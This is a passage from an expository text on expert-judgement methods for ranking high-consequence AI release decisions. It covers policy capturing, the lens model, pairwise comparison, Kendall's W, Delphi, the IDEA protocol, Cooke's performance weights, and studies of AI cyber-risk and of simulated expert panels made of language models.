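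She may be wrong about what drives her ratings. She may believe that exposure *should* matter most, in which case her ratings fall short of her own standard. Or the cases may have described exposure too mildly. An inferred weight depends on how widely the cue varies in the cases, so if "public exposure" meant a trial with ten thousand users, while she was thinking of 400 million when she divided up the points, both answers could be right.

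The difference affects how high-consequence decisions are ranked. A change that makes a popular chatbot too agreeable is easy to withdraw but reaches a huge audience, so it would rank higher by this engineer's stated weights than by her ratings. The sensible next step is to show her cases 3 and 6 and ask whether she stands by the 40-point gap.

### When cues act together

Suppose she had rated case 8 at 100 instead of 80 and left her other ratings the same. Making an update hard to reverse would still add 30 points when at most one of the other cues was present, but it would add 50 when both were. She would be treating the three cues together as worse than the sum of their separate effects. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one cue depends on the others.

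A regression that only adds up separate cues would miss this. It would give weights of 35, 15 and 25 on a base of 15, and predict 90 for case 8. The three weights would each be 5 higher than before, although only one rating has changed. The regression would still account for 95% of the variation in her ratings, an excellent fit by the usual measure, but its largest error would be on the case she considers most serious.

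Slovic ran into a similar problem when he studied two stockbrokers. Each rated how strongly he would recommend the stock of 128 invented companies, described by eleven cues such as dividend yield and trading volume. Interactions between cues accounted for only 7% of the variation in one broker's ratings and 5% in the other's. But when Slovic measured how far each effect moved the average rating, interactions made up 27% and 19% of the total. He thought the second measure might describe the brokers' thinking better.

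Slovic then showed one of the brokers graphs of his own interactions and asked him to explain them. The broker had treated rising trading volume as a good sign when the stock's recent low points were rising and a bad sign when they were falling. He explained that when a price falls with little trading, most owners are confident enough to hold on, but when it falls with heavy trading, everyone is selling. This is useful tacit knowledge, and the graph gave the broker something specific to explain. An interviewer could similarly ask an engineer who rated case 8 at 100 why the combination alarms her.

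### The lens model

Inferred weights show what an expert's ratings depend on, but they do not show whether the ratings are right. The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model connects the two. A person usually cannot observe the thing they are judging, such as the harm an update will do, and has to judge it through cues, rather as one sees an object through a lens. On one side of the lens, the cues are related to the true outcome. On the other, they are related to the person's judgement. Researchers run a regression on each side and compare them with the lens model equation:

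*r* = *G* × *Re* × *Rs* + *C* × √(1 − *Re*²) × √(1 − *Rs*²)

| Symbol | Meaning | Needs the true outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| *r* | Achievement: the correlation between the expert's judgements and the true outcomes | Yes |
| *Re* | Predictability: how closely the best weighted sum of the cues tracks the outcomes | Yes |
| *Rs* | Consistency: how closely the best weighted sum of the cues tracks the judgements | No |
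| *G* | Matching: the correlation between the predictions of those two weighted sums | Yes |
| *C* | The correlation between what the weighted sums leave unexplained in the outcomes and in the judgements | Yes |

The first product is the accuracy that comes from adding up the listed cues. An expert can lose accuracy by using the wrong weights (low *G*) or by applying good weights inconsistently (low *Rs*). Accuracy also falls when the task is hard to predict (low *Re*), which nobody can do much about. The second product is accuracy from any other source, such as an interaction between cues or a cue that the researchers left out.

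Suppose the true consequences of the eight updates depended on weights of 10, 30 and 20, so that exposure really did matter most, and that *Re* was 0.8. The engineer's original ratings follow her own weights exactly, so *Rs* is 1 and the second product is zero. The correlation between her weighted sum and the true one, *G*, is 0.71. Her achievement is then 0.71 × 0.8 × 1, or about 0.57, which is only moderate even though her ratings are perfectly consistent.

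For most AI releases, nobody knows the true outcomes. A company never learns what a model it held back would have done, some harms take years to appear, and when a decision goes well, nobody learns how bad a mistake would have been. Nobody can therefore compute *r*, *G*, *Re* or *C*, which leaves only *Rs* and the expert's own weights. With these, researchers can use policy capturing to describe an engineer's judgement but not to measure its accuracy.

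A company could compute the whole equation for a narrower question that is answered often, such as whether it will have to withdraw an update within a month. This would be worth doing, although the answers would cover only released updates, and the withdrawn ones are not necessarily those that did the most harm.

Where researchers do know the outcomes, people's judgement is moderately accurate. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled results from 259 tasks in 78 papers. Achievement averaged 0.55, matching 0.81, predictability 0.79, consistency 0.80 and *C* 0.05. The published version (2008) covers a slightly different set of 249 tasks from 86 papers and also describes achievement as fairly high.

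Inconsistency lowered achievement. Replacing each person with a regression model of their own judgements, which applies the same weights every time, would have raised average achievement from 0.55 to about 0.64. This suggests that an engineer's captured policy could be used to flag an update that she rated much lower than she usually rates similar ones, so that she could look again. It should not replace her rating, which may reflect something in the case that the model does not include.

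Karelaia and Hogarth found no significant difference in achievement between experts and novices. After allowing for differences between the tasks, experts applied their policies more consistently but did not match the true weights any better. *C* averaged 0.17 in the tasks that experts performed, compared with 0.03 for novices. One plausible reason is that experts were using information the researchers had not included in their models. Judges matched the true weights less well in tasks with more than three cues (0.71, against 0.88 in tasks with three or fewer), and most release decisions involve more than three.

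People learned most when researchers told them how the cues were actually related to the outcome. Being told only whether each judgement was right did not measurably help. AI companies can seldom tell their engineers how the cues relate to the outcome, because they do not know themselves.

These averages are only a rough guide. Karelaia and Hogarth excluded studies with no known outcome, which most resemble judging an AI release. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* also argues that earlier syntheses did not properly correct for measurement error and other flaws in the studies they combined.

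### Designing the cases

*Best Practice Recommendations for Designing and Implementing Experimental Vignette Methodology Studies* (Aguinis and Bradley, 2014) recommends at least five cases for every cue, with four or five of the cases repeated to check reliability. The eight-case example is too small by that standard. If the engineer rates case 8 only once and gives it 100, nobody can tell whether the rating reflects an interaction between cues or a mistake. Having her rate all eight cases twice, in a different order the second time, would meet the standard and show whether she meant to give case 8 a rating of 100.

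Ten cues would need at least 50 cases. Slovic's brokers took between four and five minutes per case, and at that pace an engineer would need about four hours to rate 50. Very long sets tire people, who then probably rely on one or two obvious cues.

Each added yes-or-no cue doubles the number of possible combinations, so eleven cues give 2,048. Slovic built his 128 companies from a carefully chosen sixteenth of these, but he had to assume that interactions among many cues were negligible. That assumption is risky for AI releases, because an engineer may worry most about several things going wrong together. Using every combination of four or five cues may be better than spreading the same effort over eleven.

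Real decisions create a different difficulty because their cues tend to occur together. Publishing a model's weights, for example, is both public and impossible to reverse. If every public update in a company's records was also hard to reverse, researchers could not use regression to tell which cue the engineer had responded to. They therefore often invent cases in which each cue varies independently of the others.

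Varying the cues independently produces some cases that make no sense, such as a public release of weights that nobody outside the company can see. An engineer who meets a few of these may stop taking the exercise seriously. Aguinis and Bradley suggest replacing unrealistic cases with realistic ones, or basing the cases on values found in actual settings. Both remedies bring back some of the correlation between cues, so the designer has to decide how much correlation to accept for the sake of realism. When cues are correlated, measures of a cue's importance often disagree. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* recommends the raw regression weight, which is the expected change in the rating when the cue goes up by one unit.

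Even sensible cases may be too tidy. *The importance of representative design in judgment tasks* (2002) compared forty recruiters' judgements of sixty job applicants, based on either the applicants' actual résumés or short profiles. With profiles, the recruiters agreed more with one another, gave more favourable judgements, and used the cues differently. A regression also fitted their judgements better, so a good fit on short, clean cases may be partly due to the cases themselves. An AI company could reduce the problem by attaching a few real transcripts and a test report to each description, though each case would then take longer to read.

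Invented cases also put no real pressure on the engineer. Aguinis and Bradley doubt that people respond to hypothetical high-stakes decisions, such as company mergers, as they would to real ones. An engineer may find it easy to rate a release 90 out of 100 when no manager is waiting for it.

### Why interviews should come first

The most serious design error, as with a ShadowBox scenario, is to leave out a cue. Cases based on the release policy at Ruth's company would not mention closing summaries that "read too pleased". Even if she rated a hundred of them with perfect consistency, the analysis would not show that the cue existed, because it did not vary between cases.

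Having Ruth rate records of real updates would help a little, because the missing cue would affect some of her ratings and the regression would fit them less well. But a poor fit could equally mean that she was careless, or that her cues interacted. If she gave the same record nearly the same rating a week later, carelessness would be unlikely, and it would be worth asking her what else she had seen.

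Aguinis and Bradley point out that policy capturing assumes researchers already know the important cues, and is less suitable for new or poorly understood areas. Because decisions about frontier AI are new, researchers should first interview engineers about real incidents to find out which cues to include in the cases and what engineers call them.

Interviews can also produce too many cues, and ratings help to prune them. Slovic asked one of the brokers for the minimum number of factors on which he could comfortably base a recommendation. The broker chose eleven and gave an elaborate reason for each. Only six had a significant effect on his ratings on their own, although others mattered in combination. Slovic suggested that using all eleven at once may have been too hard for him.

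The same study shows why one engineer is not enough. The first broker had recruited the second because he thought they chose stocks in a similar way, but their ratings correlated at only 0.32. The analysis showed that they differed because the first relied more on price and volume charts and the second more on company accounts. Two engineers who argue about a release could use the same kind of analysis to learn whether they disagree about the facts of the case or about how much a particular cue should count.

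Klein and MacGregor consider regression a useful check on interviews, but warn that the weights may not reflect how the expert thinks. The engineer who rated the eight updates may have recognised some of them as "another GPT-4o" and given them a number that felt right, without adding anything up. A weighted sum can predict such ratings well without describing how she arrived at them.

### How well experts know their own weights

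Researchers usually test self-insight by having people rate cases and then divide 100 points among the cues, as the engineer did. An influential 1971 review by Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found that people had poor self-insight. In *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions*, John and Edwards (1978) described earlier reviews as focusing on "serious discrepancies" between stated and inferred weights. They argued that the 1971 conclusions were no longer justifiable, if they ever had been.

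In the studies that John and Edwards reviewed, people tended to overestimate how many cues they used and how evenly they used them. In 1970, Summers and colleagues asked people to predict the economic growth of poor countries from four indicators. The participants' ratings depended significantly on far fewer indicators than they reported using. An engineer may sincerely say that she considers fifteen things before a release when her decisions depend on only three or four.

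Experience may reduce experts' insight into their own judgement. Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman, in *Analyzing the Use of Information in Investment Decision Making*, compared stockbrokers with students. According to John and Edwards, the correlation between average stated and average inferred weights was 0.79 for the students and 0.34 for the brokers. The suggested explanation was that the students had learned the task recently and were still aware of its steps, while the brokers did it automatically. This fits what interviewers find when they ask experts about routine work. Slovic and colleagues presented their experiment as an illustration of the method because their sample and cases were limited, so it is weak evidence about brokers in general.

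Some of the apparent lack of insight comes from how researchers measure importance. In his earlier study, Slovic compared the two brokers' stated points with two statistical indices. The first, based on how far each cue moved the average rating, was very close to the first broker's points, though not as close to the second's. The second index, the share of variation that each cue explained, was far from both brokers' points. Shares of variation depend on the squares of the effects, so they exaggerate the differences between strong and weak cues. In the eight-case example, weights of 30, 10 and 20 become shares of about 64%, 7% and 29%. An engineer who gave these cues roughly 50, 17 and 33 points would show perfect insight by the first index but seem mistaken by the second.

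John and Edwards also thought that the right test was whether stated weights lead to the same evaluations as the person's own ratings, not whether the weights themselves match. Cook and Stewart ran this test in 1975 on ratings of applicants for financial aid and for graduate school. The table gives the percentage of the variation in people's ratings that each set of weights accounted for.

| Weights | Financial aid (3 cues) | Graduate admissions (7 cues) |
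|---|---|---|
| Inferred from the ratings | 80% | 66% |
| Stated, averaged over seven ways of asking | 74% | 53% |
| Equal for every cue | 62% | 39% |

People's stated weights did clearly better than equal weights in both tasks. With three cues they were nearly as good as the inferred weights, but with seven they fell further behind. For a quick ranking of decisions on a few cues, asking engineers for their weights may be good enough. With more cues, the extra work of rating cases is easier to justify.

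Stated weights sometimes predict people's choices better than inferred weights do. In a 1971 field study by Huber and colleagues, 30 job applicants rated invented jobs and also stated how much they cared about five features, such as salary. Inferred weights predicted the ratings better for the 15 experienced applicants, while stated weights did so for the 15 inexperienced ones. However, the stated weights gave the top rank to the job the applicant actually took in 18 of the 30 cases, and the inferred weights did so in only 9.

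The test was noisy, since some applicants did not get the job they wanted. But it casts doubt on the assumption that the ratings reveal a person's true policy and the stated weights are a poor description of it. Perhaps people think harder about what they value when they state it than when they rate dozens of invented cases in a row. A study of AI release decisions could usefully record both the stated weights and those inferred from ratings, then check which better predicts the objections engineers later raise about real decisions.

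### Recognising one's own policy

People may know more about their own judgement than they can express by dividing 100 points among cues. Researchers can instead show someone several sets of weights, one of them inferred from that person's own ratings, and ask which is theirs. *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (Reilly and Doherty, 1992), the main source for this more optimistic view of self-insight, suggests that people can often pick out their own weights even when they are poor at stating them.

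In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policies from sets that included their colleagues' policies. They were no better at identifying the policies they had stated than those researchers had inferred from their decisions. If the doctors had known themselves mainly through their own explanations, their stated policies should have been easier to identify. The result therefore gives no reason to treat an expert's stated weights as more authentic than the inferred ones, but it does not show that the doctors recognised either well.

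*Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* (Rakow, 2014) describes these tests as a comparison between two attempts to recover a policy, one statistical and one based on the expert's own description. Either attempt can fail, so a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean that the expert lacks insight. There may have been too few cases, the regression may have left out an interaction, or the expert may have misunderstood what the points were for.

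A recognition test for AI engineers would take little effort to add. After the ratings, the interviewer could show each engineer five bar charts of cue weights, one of them inferred from her own ratings, and ask her to pick out hers. Guessing would succeed one time in five, so a single correct pick means little, but the results from twenty engineers would be informative. The other charts have to be plausible and clearly different from hers, because if the whole team weighs the cues in much the same way, choosing a colleague's chart is hardly a mistake.

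The engineer from the eight-case example might look at a chart with a tall bar for reversibility and a short one for exposure, and accept that it describes her judgement after all. She might also accept it but dislike what it shows. In that case the interviewer should record both the weights inferred from her ratings, which show how she tends to judge updates now, and the weights she states, which show how she thinks the company ought to judge them.

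## Ranking decisions and combining experts' estimates

An interview or a set of rated cases describes one person's judgement. To list high-consequence decisions, a company has to combine the judgements of many people, who will disagree about which decisions should rank highest. By this stage it should have at most a few dozen candidates, taken from interviews and company documents.

### Comparing decisions two at a time

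Most people would struggle to put a dozen decisions in order, but they can usually say which of two would be worse to get wrong. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, turns such choices into a scale. It gives each decision a positive weight *w* and assumes that the probability of a person choosing decision *i* over decision *j* is:

*P*(*i* over *j*) = *w*ᵢ / (*w*ᵢ + *w*ⱼ)

In an invented example, ten engineers compare changing the reward signal with reducing the monitoring of AI agents. Eight think a mistake about the reward signal would be worse, and two think a mistake about monitoring would be. The best estimate of *P* is 0.8, so the reward signal's weight must be four times the monitoring's weight, because 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. Only the ratio matters, so weights of 40 and 10 would give the same *P*.

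The engineers then split 6 to 4 between reducing the monitoring and making a small update to a released model, a ratio of 1.5. If the update has a weight of 1, the monitoring has 1.5 and the reward signal has 6. The model predicts that someone would choose the reward signal over the update with probability 6/7, or about 86%, although nobody has compared those two. So the company doesn't have to ask everyone about every pair. Twelve decisions make 66 pairs and forty make 780, but the engineers can divide the pairs among themselves as long as the comparisons connect all the decisions.

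If many engineers compared the reward signal with the update and split evenly, one scale would not be enough to describe their judgements. They might be thinking about hidden mistakes in one comparison and audience size in another.

A weight four times as large means that engineers choose that decision four times as often, not that the mistake would do four times the harm. If all ten thought that reward changes were very slightly worse, they would split 10 to 0 and the ratio would be infinite. Analysts can avoid an infinite ratio by adding half a vote to each side, which gives 21. With only ten votes, an uneven split can also arise by chance. If the engineers had tossed coins, they would have split 8 to 2 or more unevenly, in either direction, about 11% of the time.

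### Measuring agreement

With a shorter list, each engineer can simply rank everything. Here three engineers rank four decisions, with 1 as the most consequential.

| Decision | Engineer 1 | Engineer 2 | Engineer 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the reward signal | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Reduce the monitoring of agents | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Make a small update to a released model | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
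| Buy more chip time | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

The totals give a combined ranking, with the lowest total first. Kendall's *W* measures how closely the engineers agree, from 0 (no overall agreement) to 1 (identical rankings):

*W* = 12*S* / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*))

Here *m* is the number of people and *n* is the number of decisions. *S* measures how far apart the totals are by adding up the squares of their differences from their average. The average is 7.5 and the differences are −3.5, −1.5, 0.5 and 4.5, so *S* is 35. With three engineers and four decisions, *W* = (12 × 35) / (9 × 60) = 0.78.

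Three people ranking at random would reach a *W* of 0.78 or more about 5% of the time, so the agreement is less conclusive than it looks. Much of it also comes from everyone ranking chip time last. Without that decision, *W* falls to 0.44. A company could therefore make its engineers appear to agree by padding the list with obviously minor decisions.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) used both techniques in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* on a simpler problem, ranking hacking tasks by difficulty. They combined several rankings by a language model into one by adding up positions, then compared the result with experts' own rankings using measures such as *W* and found high agreement. Difficulty is mostly a matter of fact, but engineers ranking consequences also have to decide which harms matter most.

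### When low agreement is a finding

Suppose three safety engineers all rank the four decisions 1, 2, 3, 4 and three product managers all rank them 4, 3, 2, 1. Every decision gets a total of 15, so *W* is 0 for the six people together, although it is 1 within each team. A company that calculated only the overall figure might conclude that its staff had no consistent views and miss that the two teams hold firm, opposite ones. The safety team may be thinking of a rare disaster and the product team of faults that users meet every day.

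It therefore makes sense to calculate *W* for each team as well as for everyone. Low agreement within a team is more likely to come from noise or a badly worded question. As with rated cases, asking the same people again two weeks later would help distinguish noise from real disagreement.

Disagreement about facts also needs a different response from disagreement about values. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts and found both kinds. They regard disagreement about who is exposed to a risk as largely factual, so better evidence could in principle resolve it. Disagreement about who is responsible for a risk, such as how much blame belongs to a company that only supplied the computing power, is largely about values.

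The company can investigate if the safety and product teams disagree about how often small updates harm users, but more data will not settle a disagreement about whether a rare catastrophe matters more than a common nuisance. In that case, publishing both teams' rankings would be better than averaging them into a list that neither team believes in.

### Rating severity, likelihood and reversibility separately

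An engineer who calls one decision "more consequential" than another could mean that a mistake would be worse, more likely or harder to undo. The invented ratings below run from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most worrying.

| Decision | Severity of a mistake | Likelihood of a mistake | Difficulty of undoing it | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a model's weights to less secure computers | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3.7 | 25 |
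| Change the reward signal during a run | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.7 | 48 |
| Send a small update to all users at once | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3.7 | 45 |

All three decisions have the same average but need different precautions. Moving the weights is nearly always safe, so more testing would achieve little. A second person should probably still approve every move, because nobody can undo a theft. Changes to the reward signal need better tests, and the company could release the update to a few users first.

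Multiplying the ratings instead of averaging them ranks the decision about the weights far below the other two. Neither calculation is really justified, because the ratings are labels, not amounts. A severity of 5 might be a thousand times worse than a 4. People often choose a formula without realising that their choice determines the ranking.

In Saeri and colleagues' results, "competitive dynamics" (AI developers or states racing one another) and "dangerous capabilities" would tie in a ranking by average severity, since both scored 3.49 out of 5. But the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, compared with 16.6% for competitive dynamics.

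Murray and colleagues separately estimate how often someone attempts each kind of attack, how likely it is to succeed and how much damage it does, because AI can affect each of these differently. Precautions can also affect some factors and not others. For example, good backups make a mistake easier to undo but no less likely, so a company that had rated likelihood and ease of reversal separately would need to revise only the second rating.

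A low likelihood of a mistake is no reason to leave a decision off the list. The likelihood rating is more useful for deciding what to do about decisions already on it.

### The Delphi method

"Likely" can mean 20% to one engineer and 70% to another, so for important questions it helps to ask for numbers. The best-known way to collect them from a panel is the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed in the 1950s. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, describe the usual procedure:

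1. Each expert reads the same briefing and privately gives an estimate with written reasons.
2. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, including the reasons for unusually high or low estimates.
3. The experts revise their estimates.
4. The facilitator repeats the last two steps until the estimates stop changing much.

Anonymity would be valuable in an AI company, where a junior engineer might not want to contradict the head of research. It also makes it harder for the most confident speaker to sway the group. But people may move towards the middle of the group simply because it is the middle, so the final agreement can look more meaningful than it is.

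The method is slow and can be expensive. According to Lorenz and Fritz, a study with three rounds typically takes three to four months, and some experts charge several hundred dollars an hour. A risk assessment of five American nuclear power plants, published in 1990, used several hundred experts over several years. An AI company could afford such a study, but it might replace the model in question before a four-month study finished.

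### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol is a shorter variant of Delphi that does not aim for consensus. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, explain its four steps:

1. Investigate: each expert studies the question and privately answers it.
2. Discuss: the experts see how their answers compare, question one another's evidence, and clear up different readings of the question.
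3. Estimate: each expert privately gives a second and final answer.
4. Aggregate: the organiser combines the final answers mathematically, for example by averaging them.

The protocol divides each question into four parts. A company might ask how many of its next 100 small updates it will withdraw within 30 days. One engineer could answer as follows.

| Part of the question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is the lowest plausible number? | 1 |
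| What is the highest plausible number? | 12 |
| What is your best guess? | 4 |
| How confident are you that the true number is between your lowest and highest? | 70% |

Hemming and colleagues note that this format has been shown to reduce overconfidence. A person who has to imagine 1 withdrawal and then 12 is less likely to settle immediately on a narrow range around 4.

Engineers will state different levels of confidence, so the organiser has to convert their ranges to the same level. To turn this engineer's 70% range into a rough 80% range, the organiser multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/70, which gives a range of about 0.6 to 13. If two colleagues have best guesses of 2 and 9, the panel's estimate is the average of the three best guesses, which is 5.

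Discussion among the experts can matter more than how their estimates are combined, because it can reveal that they are interpreting a question differently. For example, one engineer might say an update was "withdrawn" if it stayed in place but the system prompt was changed, as OpenAI first did with GPT-4o, while another might not. They will give different numbers even if they agree completely about the updates.

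Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol on 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of a coral-eating starfish and the number of days the water would be warmer than 28°C. They randomly divided 76 participants into eight groups, then compared their answers with the actual values. The groups' pooled estimates were almost always more accurate than those of individuals, and the discussion and second round improved them further. Scientists regularly measure the quantities in these questions, which is a considerable advantage over most questions about AI releases.

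IDEA can also help produce the list itself. In *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security*, which dealt with AI and human enhancement, 33 participants first submitted issues, then scored everyone's issues anonymously, discussed them and scored them again. Engineers could submit decisions the same way, so the list would not depend entirely on what the organisers had thought of.

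### Cooke's performance weights

A simple average gives every expert the same influence. The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed weighting experts by how well they answer test questions from their own field, a method known as the classical model. For each question, an expert gives three numbers, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below, respectively.

The table shows invented results for two engineers who each answered 20 test questions.

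| Where the true answer fell | Expected from perfect calibration | Engineer A | Engineer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the low number | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Between the low and middle numbers | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| Between the middle and high numbers | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| Above the high number | 1 | 1 | 6 |

Engineer B was far too confident. Of the 20 correct answers, 12 fell outside B's ranges, when only two should have. The model's accuracy score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would do as badly as the engineer by chance. The score is about 0.83 for A and about one in a million for B.

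A second score rewards narrow ranges, because an expert who always answers "between zero and a billion" is accurate but uninformative. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, which examined a World Health Organization study of foodborne disease, points out that even large changes in an expert's ranges alter this second score only modestly. In practice, the weight therefore depends mostly on accuracy, so B would have almost no influence, however precise B's answers sounded.

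*A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"* defends this approach with evidence from 62 earlier studies. For each study, researchers had used some of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to compare the weighted estimates with simple averages. The commentary presents the results as clear support for weighting. They show that experts' performance on some test questions carries over to others, but they don't show that it carries over to the questions whose answers nobody can check.

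### Test questions for AI releases

According to *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance*, a good test question should be closely related to the real one, and the organisers must know the test question's answer or be about to learn it. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* describes the typical test question as one whose answer is not yet known but will be later, so engineers couldn't look it up.

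AI companies produce a great deal of data that could supply such questions. These are some possibilities.

| Test question | When the answer is available | Related decision | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will the new model score on a benchmark that nobody has run yet? | Within hours | Whether a model needs stronger safeguards | Some engineers may have seen early results |
| How many of the next 1,000 agent tasks will trigger an alert? | Within days | Whether to reduce monitoring | Counts alerts, not harm |
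| How many of 200 stored replies did reviewers mark as endorsing a false statement? | Already on file | Whether an odd tone should delay a release | Depends on the reviewers' own judgement |
| How many of last year's 60 updates did the company withdraw within a month? | Already on file | Which updates may skip the full review | Long-serving staff may remember |
| By how much will users' ratings change in next week's A/B test? | In a week | Whether to release an update | Users may reward flattery |

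All of these questions are about how often something happens or how a model performs, and none tests whether an engineer can judge how bad a mistake would be, because companies have made few catastrophic mistakes to learn from. Engineers who predict alerts accurately may be no better than anyone else at predicting the effects of a stolen model. So a company has a reasonable case for using performance weights to combine estimates of likelihood, but a much weaker case for using them to combine estimates of severity.

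### Cyber-risk models and 50 estimates per expert

SaferAI, a research organisation, has used IDEA to estimate how much AI helps criminals carry out cyberattacks. Its pilot study covered one step of an attack, creating working malware (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*). The assumed chance of success without AI was 25%. The experts looked at five hacking tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they estimated the chance that the criminals would create working malware if that task was the hardest their AI model could solve.

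The researchers invited twenty experts, and seven of them answered every question in a two-hour online workshop. For each task, the experts had seven and a half minutes to make a first estimate, five to discuss it and two and a half to revise it. They put the chance of success at 30–35% with the AI models of the time and 40–65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark. The researchers excluded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the question.

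The experts worked in two groups with identical materials. Lorenz and Fritz later found that the two groups' estimates differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. With panels this small, the estimates depend heavily on which experts accept the invitation.

The much larger main study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), presents nine models of attacks, ranging from phishing by amateurs to spying by governments. Each model combines the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per successful attack.

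A human panel worked on only one of the nine models, which covered ransomware attacks on small companies. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Over two rounds, each expert had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI capability, and give a best guess, a range, a level of confidence and reasons for each of the 50 estimates. Murray and colleagues describe such a study as a commitment of weeks or months. To reduce the work, they did not ask about steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI.

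The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no obvious limit. One expert, who had apparently overlooked the baseline, gave a figure with AI that was only a third of the figure without it. Another gave the same answer at all five capability levels. Fifty estimates may be too many for one person to make carefully.

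The researchers combined the answers by running many simulations, each using only the estimates of one randomly chosen expert. This keeps each expert's view of the attack coherent, whereas averaging every factor separately could produce a scenario that none of them believed in.

In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected damage. Murray and colleagues recommend against basing decisions on the exact numbers, which they publish so that experts can pinpoint their disagreements.

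The researchers also checked whether a reviewer would notice false probabilities. They sent him twelve, with supporting reasons, after replacing three with false ones. According to the methodology paper, he objected to all three. An AI company could similarly hide a few absurd ratings in its draft list of decisions and see whether the engineers reviewing it notice.

### The Delphi study of 272 experts

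Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round. The study covered 24 kinds of AI risk. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each one.

Each expert distributed 100 points across five severity levels, from negligible to catastrophic, instead of choosing a single level. An expert who expected minor harm but feared a catastrophe could put 70 points on "minor" and 15 on "catastrophic". A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

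On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments continued as they were. With practical, cost-effective precautions, five risks remained above 10%. These percentages are averages of the experts' beliefs, and Saeri and colleagues warn against reading them as real-world frequencies. Severity was also hard to compare across kinds of harm. The researchers acknowledge that permanent authoritarian rule, one of their examples of a catastrophe, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

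The experts in the study also rated who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for it, on scales from 1 to 5. A rating counted as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median (the middle answer) and more than 60% were exactly on it. The experts reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Some of this difference may come from the scale, since no answer can be higher than a median of 5. Even so, a company should probably expect quick agreement on the top and bottom of its list and long arguments about the middle.

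The wording of the question made a large difference to the rankings. Every expert also chose the three risks that concerned them most, and overreliance on AI ranked eighth by this measure but twentieth by severity. The groups answering differed slightly, because only experts in a risk rated its severity, but the gap is a good reason to ask engineers more than one question about each decision.

The study ranks risks, such as "power centralization", rather than decisions that an engineer might be asked to approve. To use the results, a company would still have to work out which of its own decisions make each risk more likely.

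### Language models as panel members

Language models could make these protocols much cheaper. Lorenz and Fritz gave a model five personas, such as a malware specialist and an intelligence analyst, and had them estimate quantities as a panel. Another copy of the model acted as facilitator when there was more than one round.

They first tested the panels on questions with known answers, from three benchmarks of how well AI agents perform security tasks. They hid one result, showed the panel the rest and asked it to estimate the missing figure. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimates and true results was 0.91 to 0.98, and the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other results gave errors of 12 to 20 points. Both models are now well behind the best available, so newer ones would probably do better.

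When the researchers concealed the names of the agents and benchmarks, the panels' estimates became little better than noise. This shows that the panels were relying on information about particular AI systems, not just on patterns in the numbers. They may therefore be less reliable inside a company, where the models may have very little information about an unreleased system or the company's own procedures.

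Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three studies that had used human experts.

| Human study | Result with language models |
|---|---|
| SaferAI's malware pilot | GPT-5.1 was 5.0 percentage points from one human group on average, and Opus 4.1 was 12.8 |
| SaferAI's ransomware panel | Close to the human experts on probabilities, but further away on numbers of attackers and attempts |
| A 2019 study of melting ice sheets and sea levels | About half the human estimate for 2050 under strong warming |

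In the malware pilot, GPT-5.1 was closer to one of the human groups than the two groups were to each other. In the ransomware study, both models at first estimated ransom payments below the level without AI. According to the briefing, 30% of victims paid, and the average payment was $550,000. The models' written reasoning showed that most of the personas had multiplied the two figures to get the average over all victims. After the researchers clarified the question, GPT-5.1's answers were within 6% of the human median. Testing questions on a language model could therefore be an easy way to find ambiguous wording before asking busy engineers.

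Murray and colleagues ran their own simulated panel on the ransomware model, using Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. The ransomware model multiplies these factors, so the differences compounded, and the human panel's estimate of the increase in total damage could be more than ten times higher than the simulated panel's.

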